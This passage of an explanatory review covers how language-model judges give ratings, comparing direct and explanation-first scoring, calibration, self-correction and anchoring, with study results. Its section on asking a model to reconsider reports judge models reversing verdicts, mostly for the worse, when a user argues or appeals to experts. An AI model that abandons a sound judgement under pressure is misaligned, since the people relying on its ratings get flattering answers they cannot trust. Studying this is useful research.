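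With Gemini, the calibrated votes had a lower error than the majority vote on all eight tests, and their error fell on every test as the number of votes rose from 4 to 12. On the factuality test with 12 votes, their error was 0.451, against 0.647 for the majority vote. The method needs labelled examples, and a researcher studying moral opinions, for example, may not have them. All the models reasoned before voting, so the experiment shows how to combine explanation-first judgements but doesn't test whether they are better than direct ones.

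Combining several scores still helps newer models. In *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, Lail (2026) found that doing so raised the accuracy of a GPT-5.4 judge by 9.8 points, at five times the cost.

### Training the model to give a better number

Another option is to train the judge model to give a more accurate number after its explanation. Ordinary training rewards the model for putting probability on the correct token but doesn't account for how far the other numbers are from the correct one. If the correct score is 1, the model is penalized as much for putting probability on a 5 as on a 2.

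Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, added a penalty that depends on distance. For an item $x$, an explanation $e$ and a correct score $y^*$, their training objective is to minimise

$$\lambda\Big(\sum_{y} p(y \mid x, e)\,y - y^*\Big)^2 - \log p(e, y^* \mid x)$$

The first part is the squared difference between the mean score and the correct one. The second is the ordinary objective, which trains the model to write the explanation and the score. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments.

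The training has two stages because a model that learns from another model's explanations will later have to base its scores on its own. In the first stage, the model learns from explanations written by GPT-4. It then writes its own explanation and score for each training item, and the researchers replace the score with the correct one. In the second stage, they go back to the original model and train it on these new examples.

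With Mistral-7B, the average Pearson correlation with the reference scores on four tests was as follows.

| Training | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 0.488 | 0.557 |
| Squared gap included, explanations from GPT-4 | – | 0.556 |
| Squared gap, or TRACT's full two-stage method | 0.623 | 0.650 |

Explanations helped, but how the researchers trained the model and read the number mattered more. A model trained on the squared gap without explanations scored 0.623, while one trained in the ordinary way with explanations scored 0.557. With the squared gap, explanations added another 0.027, and only when the model had learned from explanations it wrote itself. GPT-4 produced the scores in the training data and in one of the four tests, so part of the improvement comes from matching GPT-4 rather than people.

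TRACT normally draws one explanation per item, so it doesn't restore the disagreement between explanations. It can still reduce overconfidence. The squared gap between predicted and correct scores is smallest when the mean score predicted after an explanation equals the average correct score of items with similar explanations, so an explanation that offers only a vague compliment shouldn't lead to a near-certain 5.

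Two other projects trained judges to match the distribution of human opinion directly. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this for evaluations, and *Judging with Confidence* (Li and colleagues, 2025) did it for preferences. The second found that training made the models' stated probabilities better calibrated and reduced their bias towards text in a particular position.

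### A test against what customers did

Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, compared direct and explanation-first predictions with real outcomes. The three researchers work at Amity Group, a company whose models predict how shoppers will behave. They gave a model a customer's purchase history and an offer, asked whether the customer would act, and read the prediction in three ways:

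- For the direct reading, the model had to answer yes or no at once, and the prediction was the rescaled probability of "yes".
- For the explanation-first reading, the model wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice. The researchers stopped it there, added the same yes/no request and read the probability in the same way.
- For the stated probability, the model gave a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict.

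Reading the number after the explanation is close to two-step elicitation, and the comparison is clean because the final request is identical. The four tests covered grocery coupons and online vouchers in Southeast Asia, grocery campaigns in the United States, and customers' reactions when a shop stopped selling a product. The researchers used GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B, both in its original form and in four versions with further training.

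The direct reading ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons. The table shows its advantage in AUC points, where one point is 0.01.

| Model | Coupons | Vouchers | US campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no further training | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Trained on many tasks, answer first | +1.5 | +8.4 | – |
| Trained on invented customer profiles | +9.5 | +14.5 | – |
| Trained to explain first | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |
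| Trained on the US campaigns, answer first | – | – | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | +1.4 |

In the thirteenth comparison, on discontinued products, the explanation-first reading put all 380 cases in the same category. A direct reading of the same model reached an AUC of 0.766, so the model had useful information that its explanation-first answers didn't show.

The GPT-5.5 comparison differs from the others because users can't see that model's token probabilities. The researchers compared a number given before the written reasons with one given after them, and the model may have done hidden reasoning in both cases.

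Kraisingkorn and colleagues report that a result as lopsided as 12 out of 13 would happen by chance only about 0.3% of the time. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but several of them use the same customers or the same model, so the 0.3% figure overstates the strength of the evidence. The size of the gap also depends heavily on training. The original Qwen model had small gaps in both directions, and most rating studies use models that haven't been trained for the specific task.

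Two controls help to explain the loss. In the order-only test, which is the rating-first control, the model always gave both a decision and an explanation on the voucher data, and only their order changed. The AUC was 0.736 with the decision first and 0.649 with the explanation first, so the request to explain didn't cause the loss. The other control inserted an empty or neutral reasoning block before the answer. The AUC was 0.745 and 0.744 with these blocks and 0.748 without them, so the format didn't cause the loss either, and the remaining possible cause is the content of the explanations.

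The explanations often left out the strongest predictor. On the coupon test, this was how often the customer had used coupons before, which only 17% of the explanations mentioned. In the model trained to explain first, the rank correlation between this rate and the prediction was 0.716 with the direct reading and 0.305 after an explanation. On the US campaigns, the strongest predictor was the campaign's past record, which 0.2% of the explanations mentioned. Its correlation with the same model's predictions fell from 0.790 with the direct reading to 0.456 after an explanation.

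The explanations instead relied on stock phrases, often about the customer being careful with money. A third of the explanations for the US campaigns began with one of the three most common openings. Similar explanations led to equal predictions, which made the ranking coarser. By contrast, the model trained on the US campaigns to answer before explaining often began its explanations with the campaign's record. The correlation between its predictions and that record barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.720, and its AUC fell by only 3 points.

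In Kraisingkorn and colleagues' procedure, the customer's history was still in the prompt when the model answered, so the model could have used the coupon rate, but it mostly didn't. They compare the explanation to a bottleneck and argue that evidence missing from it can't be recovered later, which isn't strictly true of this procedure. The result is more worrying for two-step elicitation than a strict bottleneck would be, because it means that repeating the item in the second prompt may not protect a rating from a poor explanation.

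Training on explanations may have taught the model to reason badly. The researchers gave another model each customer's outcome and had it write an explanation. About half of its drafts for customers who didn't act gave a reason that was false for that customer. A filter removed those drafts by requiring every fact to appear in the prompt, but an explanation can pass and still leave out the most useful fact.

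The results look very different on the Brier score. The table shows the three readings on the coupon test for the model trained on many tasks. In this test, 19.9% of customers used the coupon.

| Reading | AUC | Brier score | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.697 | 0.469 | 75.9% |
| Explanation first | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21.3% |
| Stated probability | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22.2% |

The direct reading ranked customers best but predicted that three quarters of them would use the coupon. Explaining first more than halved the Brier score. But answering 19.9%, the overall rate, for every customer would score 0.159, better than both of these readings. Only the stated probability did slightly better than that.

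It is easier to correct predictions that are too high overall than predictions that are in the wrong order. If some outcomes are known, a researcher can lower all the direct predictions without changing their ranking, but this kind of adjustment can't restore a ranking that the explanation has scrambled. The stated probability doesn't help every model either. It lowered the AUC by 4.6 points for the model trained on the US campaigns, whose direct predictions already had a good Brier score of 0.104.

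All four tests concern yes/no outcomes in retail, and two use private data. The results may not hold for scores from 1 to 5, and customer behaviour may be unusually hard to explain in words. Where the researchers could fit a standard statistical model to the same data, it predicted better than any of the language models.

### Why a narrower distribution may not be the cause

Kraisingkorn and colleagues found that the models whose predictions became most extreme did not lose the most accuracy, as would be expected if the narrowing caused the loss. On the US campaigns, the original Qwen model gave the most extreme predictions after explaining, with 68% of them near 0 or 1, but it lost only 3.9 AUC points. The version trained to explain first gave fewer extreme predictions and lost 9.3 points.

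Wang and colleagues also found that the model whose scores narrowed more lost less accuracy. When the models scored single replies on RewardBench, explaining before rating cut the spread of GPT-4o's scores by 62% and its accuracy by 0.6 points, while it cut Llama's spread by 41% and its accuracy by 6.6 points. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that more narrowing means more harm.

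This makes sense for any measure based on order. If an explanation moves one prediction from 0.6 to 0.99 and another from 0.4 to 0.01, both become more extreme but the first is still higher, so the AUC stays the same. The ranking gets worse only if predictions become equal or switch order.

Two predictions could switch order because of chance or because of a consistent bias. In the essay example the cause is chance, because the model happens to write one explanation rather than another, and averaging the scores over enough explanations corrects the order. Averaging doesn't correct a consistent bias. If nearly every explanation leaves out the customer's past use of coupons, the average prediction will barely reflect it.

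Kraisingkorn and colleagues found that averaging over three samples recovered only 28% of the gap. Averaging three samples removes two thirds of the variance due to the choice of explanation, so chance probably isn't the main cause of the loss in their tests. This argument is rough because AUC doesn't improve in proportion to the variance removed. Their evidence about the missing predictor is also only a correlation across four comparisons for which they had every explanation. Editing the coupon rate into the explanations and measuring the AUC again would be a stronger test.

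The variance example therefore explains why scores look more certain after an explanation, but only partly explains why they can be less accurate. A researcher who sees a narrow distribution should generate more explanations and average their scores. If the average is still less accurate than a direct rating, the researcher should then check what information the explanations leave out.

### People who explain before they rate

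People can also make worse judgements when they explain their reasons first. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked for the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. The average correlation between the students' ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams and 0.55 for the others.

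Wilson and Schooler suggest that people don't know exactly why they like a jam, so they settle on reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words, then adjust their ratings to fit. Something similar happened in the retail tests, where the models wrote about careful shoppers and neglected a dull but useful number. The comparison is limited because the experts' ranking isn't a correct answer in the way that a used coupon is, and a student who disagrees with it may like a different jam.

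Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used findings like this to predict where chain-of-thought would harm language models. They chose six kinds of task on which thinking in words makes people perform worse. Models also did worse on three of them when they used chain-of-thought: judging whether strings of letters follow a hidden grammar, recognising faces, and learning categories that have exceptions. The largest drop was on the grammar task, where OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly.

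On the other three tasks, reasoning left the models' performance about the same or improved it. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between people and models, such as people's much smaller working memory. Human results can therefore suggest hypotheses about models, but they don't reliably predict how reasoning will affect any one task. None of the three tasks on which reasoning hurt performance asked for a rating, but people can often do them well without being able to say how, as with tasting jam.

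## Longer procedures: exploring several lines of reasoning and revising a first answer

In two-step elicitation, the score depends on whichever explanation the model happens to write. Two longer procedures are meant to reduce this dependence. In tree-of-thought prompting, the model explores several lines of reasoning and drops the unpromising ones. In self-correction prompting, it criticises its first answer and writes a better one. Researchers developed both mainly for problems with right answers, so it isn't obvious that either should help with ratings.

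### Tree-of-thought prompting

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that a model writing an ordinary chain-of-thought can't go back and try a different step. They tested this with the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, using each once, by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. About 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step, roughly the first three words (such as "4 + 9").

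Their procedure searches a tree of partial solutions, each consisting of the problem and the steps taken so far:

1. The model proposes several possible next steps for each partial solution.
2. The model rates each resulting partial solution on how likely it is to lead to an answer.
3. A program keeps the $b$ partial solutions with the highest ratings and discards the rest.
4. The cycle repeats until the solutions are complete.

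This version is called breadth-first search. In depth-first search, the program follows the most promising step as far as it can and backtracks to an earlier partial solution when a rating falls below a threshold.

Take the numbers 2, 8, 8 and 14, which appear in a prompt from *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024). These are four of the possible first steps:

| Step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
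|---|---|---|
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 8, 10, 14 | No |
| 8 ÷ 2 = 4 | 4, 8, 14 | Yes: (14 − 8) × 4 |
| 14 + 2 = 16 | 8, 8, 16 | No |
| 2 × 8 = 16 | 8, 14, 16 | No |

The model has to estimate the last column. In Yao and colleagues' version, it tries a few quick calculations for each candidate and then rates the chance of making 24 from the remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It rates each candidate three times. Suppose the program counts these ratings as 2, 1 and 0. If 4, 8, 14 gets two "sure" ratings and a "maybe", its total is 5. The set 8, 8, 16 might get three "maybe" ratings, for a total of 3, because 8 + 16 makes 24 but leaves an 8 unused. A search that keeps only one candidate then continues with 4, 8, 14 and can finish in two more steps. But if the model overlooks (14 − 8) × 4 and rates 4, 8, 14 "impossible", the search discards the only one of these four candidates that works.

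Tree-of-thought prompting therefore depends on graded judgements, and in this game the model explains its reasoning before giving each rating. When Yao and colleagues used the weaker GPT-3.5 to rate the steps that GPT-4 proposed, success fell from 74% to 64%. With the roles swapped, success was only 31%, so proposing mattered more than rating in this game.

Bad ratings also made the search miss solutions in small crosswords, where GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct word as impossible because it was rare or obsolete. A search that ignored these ratings found the solutions to three puzzles that the normal search had missed. But it got fewer words right overall (41.5% against 60%), so the ratings helped despite their errors.

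The original results, from May 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly, 4.0% with chain-of-thought and 9.0% with a majority vote over 100 chains. Tree-of-thought solved 45% when it kept one candidate at each step and 74% when it kept five. Using the answer key to pick the best of 100 chains solved 49%, with about as much generated text as tree-of-thought. The gains were much smaller on tasks GPT-4 already did well, from 86% to 90% on GSM8K and from 82% to 83% on StrategyQA. Researchers are still developing the method, and *Framework of Thoughts* (2026) includes a recent implementation.

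This could be adapted to essay marking by having the model generate several explanations, choose the best and then give a score. Yao and colleagues used a similar procedure for creative writing, in which GPT-4 voted for the best of five plans and then the best of five passages. In 100 pairs, human readers preferred the resulting passage 41 times and a chain-of-thought passage 21 times.

But picking the best explanation for a mark is different from picking the best plan for a story. Discarding a branch makes sense when it is a dead end, but a favourable and a critical explanation of the same essay can both be right. In the earlier essay example, a model that always votes for a favourable explanation would give the essay about 3.9 every time, well above the overall mean of 3.22.

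### Self-correction and the case against it

Self-correction usually involves three prompts. The model answers, criticises its answer, and answers again with the criticism included in the prompt. For example, it might give an essay a 3, identify a counterargument it overlooked in the last paragraph, and raise the score to a 4. Self-Refine (Madaan et al., 2023) repeats the critique and revision with a single model and no extra training. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) has the model write down lessons from a failed attempt and keeps them in memory for the next one.

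Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that many of the reported gains did not come from self-correction. Some earlier experiments, including Reflexion's, had used the answer key to stop the loop once the model was right, so the model could not spoil a correct answer and its accuracy could only rise. With the key, two rounds of correction raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA. But each question has five options, so picking at random among the untried ones would have fixed half the errors in two rounds and reached 87.9%.

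Without the key, accuracy fell in every case (all figures in percent):

| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two rounds | CommonsenseQA, first answer | CommonsenseQA, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably tell whether their answers were right. They suggested that asking a model for feedback may also make it more likely to change its answer, especially when the other options look plausible.

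They also found a problem with a Self-Refine result on a writing task with fixed constraints. The critique prompt described the task more fully than the original prompt did. Once they put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

A little algebra shows why revision is risky for a model that is usually right. If a model's first answers have accuracy $a$, and revision fixes a share $f$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $g$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

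$$(1-a)f - ag$$

If 50% of the first answers are right, revision helps when the model fixes wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoils right ones. If 90% are right, the rate of fixing has to be more than nine times the rate of spoiling.

### Replies to the objection

One response is to give the model outside information, such as search results or the output of a program. Huang and colleagues' claim concerns models working alone, so this approach doesn't contradict it. Outside checks work well for code and arithmetic, but for an essay mark the most obvious check is another marker's opinion, which the judge model was supposed to replace.

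*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves if the temperature is zero and the prompt doesn't hint that the answer is wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, with a prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect, and both models got worse.

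Developers have also built more checking into models' own reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' mathematical reasoning and found that the models could recover within the same reply, even without special training as reasoning models. A model that has already checked its work may gain less from a separate request to check it.

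*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for self-correction. It tested five models without outside feedback. Gains were large on SAT problems, which ask for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula and are hard to solve but easy to check. Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 75.6% to 93.6%. Revision made a correct answer wrong on at most 2.1% of all problems for any model.

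Results were weaker on questions whose answers were harder to check. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Haiku corrected 12.75% of all answers and made 13.25% wrong, so its accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Across the BBEH tasks, the average gain tended to be larger where two judge models rated the answers easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). Tasks that scored low on both checkability and reasoning, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss.

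Haiku also did worse at Codenames, a word-association game in which many clues are reasonable. When asked to review its first clue, it replaced the clue in about 99% of turns, so the request to review worked as a request for a new clue.

Stav and colleagues compared one call to the model with two or three, but did not test whether using the extra calls to get independent answers would have worked as well. Even so, models can correct themselves when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so the general claim that they can't is now too strong. Ratings rarely meet that condition, since deciding whether a 3 is the right mark for an essay is about as hard as marking it.

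### Asking a model to reconsider its score

If a model gives an essay a 3 and is then shown its score and explanation and asked to reconsider, it might keep the 3, move towards the middle of the scale, or treat the request as a sign that the 3 was wrong. Few studies test this directly with numerical ratings. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) included an evaluate–reflect–verdict loop among its grader designs, but its best grader combined independent gradings instead. Most of the other evidence concerns choices between two options, or scores from a source other than the model's own first rating.

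When models choose between options, they mostly keep their first answer if they can see it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. Seeing the answer also made the model more confident, although this gave it no new information.

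In a separate test on odd and even numbers, the researchers replaced the model's first answer with a wrong one, and the model rejected it about three quarters of the time, so it was not just copying. An essay score is harder to check, so a model may be more likely to keep whatever score it is given.

Disagreement had a much stronger effect. When the advice contradicted a hidden first answer, the model lost about 2.6 times as much confidence as it should have, given the adviser's stated accuracy. It gave supporting advice close to the correct weight.

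Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found a similar contrast when GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of chatbot replies. None of 200 verdicts changed after a neutral request to reconsider, but 49% changed when the researchers argued for the reply the judge had rejected, and 74% changed when the argument appealed to experts. Of the changes that could be compared with human preferences, 64% were for the worse.

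In a second experiment, they chose which reply to argue for regardless of the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported that verdict. This time 19.4% of verdicts changed, but the judges chose the favoured reply slightly less often than after a neutral request. These figures imply that about 9% of verdicts moved towards the favoured reply and 11% away from it. Some judges therefore abandoned a verdict after an argument for it, which suggests that they were reacting more to being challenged than to the argument itself.

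A follow-up question may be a particularly bad way to get a second opinion. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models often accepted a user's objection in conversation, yet frequently picked the right answer when judging the same two answers side by side. For ratings, this suggests putting two explanations in a new prompt without saying which was written first.

### Anchoring on an earlier score

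People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one, an effect called anchoring. A simple model of anchoring on a score is

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-w)\,s_{\text{fresh}} + w\,s_{\text{shown}}$$

where $s_{\text{fresh}}$ is the score the model would give without seeing an earlier one, and $w$ is the weight it puts on the score shown. If the model sees its own score, the two are usually about equal, so the new score will hardly change whatever $w$ is. A stable score therefore doesn't show that the model has checked it. To measure $w$, a researcher has to show the model a different score.

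*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier score affects a new rating, using eight judge models and 20 texts rated from 0 to 5. The prompt described each text as a revision, though it was unchanged, and gave a random "prior score" below the pass mark of 4. Scores fell clearly for seven of the eight models, by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B.

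The simple model fits some of their results. For one summary, each extra point in the score shown raised GPT-4.1's new score by 0.267 points. The scores shown averaged 2.475, which is 1.77 below its average fresh score of 4.245, so the simple model predicts a fall of 0.267 × 1.77, or 0.47 points. The actual fall was 0.43.

GPT-4.1 rated a piece of creative writing lower when the prompt included a prior score. It gave the piece 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when told only that it was a revision, and an average of 4.36 with a prior score. The rating was almost the same whether the score shown was 1.0 or 3.9. GPT-4.1 may have treated any low score as a sign that the text had failed before, but that prompt also included a line with the attempt number, so the score may not be the only cause.

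Showing GPT-4.1 an earlier score lowered its rating of the summary by 0.43 points, and by 0.63 points when it had to analyse each criterion before scoring. The ratings given with an earlier score shown were nearly identical (3.82 and 3.83), so the larger drop came from a higher rating when no earlier score was shown. Warning the model to ignore the earlier score didn't reduce the drop either. This test used one model and one text, and the earlier score wasn't the model's own and came without an explanation.

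In *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a judge model scored a text from 1 to 5, read each other's scores and explanations, and revised their own over four rounds. The researchers tested six models on 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries that humans had also rated. The table gives the results for the essays, whose human scores averaged 3.49. The typical error is the root mean squared difference from those scores.

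| Procedure | Average score | Typical error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, no revision | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.504 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 0.73 | 0.451 |
| One strict and one lenient judge | 2.90 | 0.94 | 0.424 |
| Strict and lenient, scores hidden | 2.77 | 1.04 | 0.399 |

Of these experiments, the one with the neutral pair is closest to a model rereading its own work. Both copies used the same prompt at temperature zero, so they probably began with nearly the same score and explanation. Revision changed the average very little and slightly reduced agreement with people. On the summaries, the error rose only from 0.682 to 0.687.

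The final average of the strict and lenient judges was well below the midpoint of the scores such judges gave when working alone. Hiding the numbers didn't prevent this, so the written criticism was probably enough to pull the scores down. This is a reason to be careful with critique prompts, since a model told to find faults in an essay will usually find some.

Evidence from real grading is harder to interpret. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) studied chat-based exams in which a model updated a student's assessment after each turn. When the same model and a different one graded the finished transcripts afresh, their grades often differed from the originals. The different model's grades matched the originals exactly in only 35% of cases, while the two sets of fresh grades matched each other in 65%. Earlier judgements may have influenced later ones, but about half the disagreement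 disappeared when the researchers combined the partial grades consistently.

In *Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (2025), 137 of 185 student appeals reviewed with the help of language models led to a new grade, and the average rose from 21.6 to 34.4. Some of the original grades were plainly wrong, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from models favoring higher grades just because students complained.

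A better experiment would show a model its own explanation with either its real score, a score one point higher or a score one point lower, and then ask neutrally for a final rating. In a fourth, control condition, the model would rate the item again without seeing its earlier explanation or score. Comparing the ratings from all four conditions with human ratings would separate useful correction from anchoring.

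### What each procedure feeds back, and what it costs

The procedures differ mainly in what the model sees before it gives its final answer. The number of calls is for one item.

| Procedure | What the model sees before the final answer | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | The item | 1 |
| Two-step elicitation | The item and an explanation | 2 |
| Average over $n$ explanations | The item and one explanation at a time | $2n$ |
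| Self-correction with a critique | Its first answer and a critique | 3, plus 2 for each further round |
| Two judges, four rounds of revision | The other judge's score and explanation | 10 |
| Tree-of-thought, Game of 24 | The partial solutions with the best ratings | About 280 |

The last figure follows from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which counts about 70 partial solutions per puzzle and four calls for each, three of which are ratings.

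A fair comparison gives each procedure the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues compared debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote on arithmetic problems in this way. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K and majority vote reached 88.2%. For ratings, the ten calls in Song and colleagues' procedure could instead be used for five separate explanations, each followed by a score, and a mistake in one couldn't spread to the others.

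## Ratings of text and student work: does explaining bring them closer to human ratings?

Researchers have tested explanation-first ratings most often on written text, where they can compare the model's scores with human ones. Asking for reasons greatly increased agreement with human raters in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in a few. The results differ partly because the experiments counted different things as reasoning. One of the best-known early methods didn't ask the model to reason about the text it was rating.

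### Evaluation steps written in advance

In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task, such as rating a summary of a news article, and a definition of the quality to rate, such as coherence. The prompt ended with "Evaluation Steps:", and the model continued with a list: find the article's main points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, then give a score from 1 to 5. The researchers added this list to the prompt for rating the summaries and asked for only the score. They called the list a chain of thought, but the model wrote it without seeing any summary, so by the definitions used here each score was a direct rating with longer instructions.

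The list of steps made little difference. The average Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.514 with the steps and 0.500 without them on SummEval, a set of machine-written news summaries that people had rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). On SummEval, the generated steps raised the correlation with human ratings for three qualities and lowered it for fluency. On Topical-Chat, a set of chatbot replies, they did not significantly change the correlation for three qualities and lowered it for the fourth, whether the reply used the facts supplied. Chiang and Lee weren't surprised, because the steps often just paraphrased the instructions.

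### The explanation that came too late

Chiang and Lee then dropped the steps and compared four ways of asking for the rating:

- Score only: the prompt ended with the name of the quality and "(score only):", as in G-Eval.
- Free text: the prompt ended with a question, such as how coherent the sample is on a given scale, and didn't restrict the reply.
- Rate-explain: the model gave the number and then explained it.
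- Analyse-rate: the model analysed the text and then gave the number.

They averaged 20 sampled ratings for each item. The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings.

| Quality | Score only | Free text | Rate-explain | Analyse-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
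| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Topical-Chat: use of facts | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Scores correlated better with human ratings on all eight qualities when the model analysed the text before rating it than when it gave only a score. They also did so when the model explained its rating afterwards, even though the explanation could no longer influence the score. On SummEval, the average correlation was 0.35 for score only, 0.50 for rate-explain and 0.52 for analyse-rate, so rate-explain achieved about 85% of the improvement seen with analyse-rate. On Topical-Chat, the averages were 0.44, 0.54 and 0.60, and rate-explain achieved about 59% of the improvement.

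Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating afterwards tends to give one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ratings. This is possible because the request to explain is already in the prompt when the model produces the number.

Much of the apparent benefit of explaining may come from comparing it with a poor "score only" prompt. ChatGPT's free-text replies mostly contained only a number, just like its score-only replies, yet they agreed with human ratings much better. On Topical-Chat, the free-text average matched the rate-explain average of 0.54, although the free-text prompt didn't ask for an explanation. Anticipation could still account for some of the remaining benefit, especially for relevance on SummEval, where free text did slightly worse than score-only and rate-explain did much better.

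Explaining also made the results more stable. When Chiang and Lee lowered the sampling temperature to 0.3, or told the model to behave like a human annotator, the correlation with human ratings fell for G-Eval's prompt but hardly changed for the two formats with explanations. They recommended always asking ChatGPT to explain its rating, and found no significant difference between explaining before the rating and explaining after it.

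### Reasons first or score first

In *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024) found a larger advantage for analysing before rating. They asked Falcon-7B-instruct, a small open-weight model, to rate customers' satisfaction in dialogues from an internal Amazon dataset. Analysing first did better than rating first on 85% of their measures. The Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.23 when the model analysed first and 0.10 when it rated first.

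The 85% figure refers to 12 of 14 statistics, all calculated from one comparison. The rating-first model also more or less failed at the task. When the researchers divided the ratings into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, it recognised only 1% of the satisfactory dialogues, so it was rating almost everything unsatisfactory. The prompts differed in content as well as order, since only the analysis-first prompt included instructions to consider the user's goal, the user's feedback and the system's responses. Those instructions could have helped even if the number had come first.

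Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, compared prompts that were more alike. They had four OpenAI models rate 25 sets of dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), and some of the prompts differed only in the order of two fields in the reply, "score" and "reasons". One version of GPT-4 gave an average of 3.13 for a score alone, 3.26 when the score came before the reasons and 5.34 when it came after them. For this version, asking for reasons made little difference unless they came before the score. A later version of GPT-4 was an exception, averaging 7.69 with the score first and 7.54 with the reasons first.

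Because 10 was the worst score, the higher numbers mean that the models judged more harshly after giving reasons. This may be because the prompt told the models to weigh the number of issues more heavily than their impact, and a model that has just listed the issues can follow that rule more easily. When the researchers removed the special rules in a test on one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the formats differed less.

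### A change in level and a gain in agreement

Chen and colleagues had no human ratings, so their experiment can't show whether 5.34 is better than 3.26. A single formula separates a change in level from a gain in agreement. Let the model's scores have mean $\bar{m}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ across the items, let the human scores have mean $\bar{h}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$, and let $r$ be the Pearson correlation between them. The average squared difference between model and human is

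$$(\bar{m}-\bar{h})^2 + (\sigma_m-\sigma_h)^2 + 2\sigma_m\sigma_h(1-r)$$

The first term measures the difference in level, the second the difference in spread, and the third falls as the correlation rises.

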